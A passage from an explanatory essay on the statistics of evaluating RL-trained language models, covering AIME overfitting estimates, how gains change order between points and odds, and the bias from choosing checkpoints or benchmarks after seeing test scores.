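If the true shifted gain is half the matched gain, detecting the difference between them takes about eight times as many problems on each test as detecting the matched gain. The difference is half the size of the matched gain, which multiplies the number of problems needed by four, and combining two equally noisy gains doubles that number. More training runs also help, because researchers can calculate the difference for each run and see how much it varies.

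The re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge whether a difference on AIME exams is large enough to count. They ran each model ten times per exam. These are the gains for five models trained with RL, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 (points) | AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
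| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret gains that appear only on the 2024 exam as overfitting. Random variation in the model's answers is unlikely to explain LIMR's 10-point gain, because with ten runs it contributes an error of only about 1.6 points. The extra runs don't reduce the error from having only 30 problems, which depends on how the gain is spread. That error is 5.5 points if three problems went from never solved to always solved, but 2.6 points if ten problems each became 30 percentage points more likely to be solved.

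In the first case, the 10.9-point difference between LIMR's two gains is less than two standard errors, even before adding the error from the 2025 exam. In the second case, with a similar error on both exams, the difference is about three standard errors. Results for each problem would show which case is closer to the truth. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove overfitting during RL, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably memorised some of the 2024 problems before that training began.

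### Points, percentages and odds

Two gains can also change order when the unit changes. Chen and colleagues' results for the 7B model after RL provide an example.

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Score before (%) | 68.80 | 88.40 |
| Score after (%) | 74.04 | 91.72 |
| Gain in points | 5.24 | 3.32 |
| Gain as a share of the starting score | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Share of errors removed | 16.8% | 28.6% |
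| Odds after, divided by odds before | 1.29 | 1.45 |

The gain is larger on MATH in points and relative to the starting score, but larger on GSM8K in odds and in the share of errors removed. The starting score on GSM8K left room for a gain of at most 11.6 points. Dividing by the starting score exaggerates gains from very low scores, which distorted the Transferability Index.

Transfer can look weak just because the two tests have different starting scores. A method that multiplied the odds of success by 1.5 on every test would gain 10 points from a starting score of 50%, but only 3.1 points from 90% and 2.3 from 5%. If the matched test starts at 50% and a much harder shifted test starts at 5%, the gain in points on the shifted test would be less than a quarter of the gain on the matched test, although the odds improved equally on both.

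Points are the natural unit for knowing how many more problems a model will solve. A general claim that a method helps less under shift is more convincing if it holds in both points and odds. A well-established reversal, with a gain in distribution and a loss under shift, would hold in either unit, because changing the unit can't turn a gain into a loss.

### Choosing after seeing the shifted scores

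All these calculations assume that researchers fixed the model and the test before looking at the results. Suppose instead that they score 20 versions of a model on a shifted test and report the best. If all 20 are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, independent of the others, the best score will be too high by an average of 5.6 points. The inflation is usually smaller in practice because successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other. However, the starting model has only one version, so its score gets no such boost.

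Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. They split the test problems in half and picked the checkpoint from each run that did best on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 points on that half but only 0.05 on the other, so almost all of the apparent advantage was luck.

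A checkpoint picked for its score on shifted problems may really be better on that kind of problem, not just lucky. But the researchers have then used shifted problems to develop the method, so the test no longer measures how it does on a kind of problem that played no part in its development. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a study of image classifiers, calls this "oracle" selection and distinguishes it from selection using data from the training sources. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that the 2020 study found most gains on one shifted test, Colored MNIST, vanished when the test environment was not used for selection.

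*AIPO* (2026) uses a cleaner procedure for RL on language models. It sets aside part of the training data, scores every method on it every ten steps, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. It never uses the test sets to choose a checkpoint. Someone who wants to choose a checkpoint for robustness can use one shifted test to choose it and a different one for the final result.

Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results causes the same problem. If a method has no effect on any of ten independent shifted tests, there is about a 22% chance that at least one shows a significant gain at the usual threshold. If a paper reports only that test, the method will appear to transfer, and readers can't correct for the choice without knowing about the other nine.
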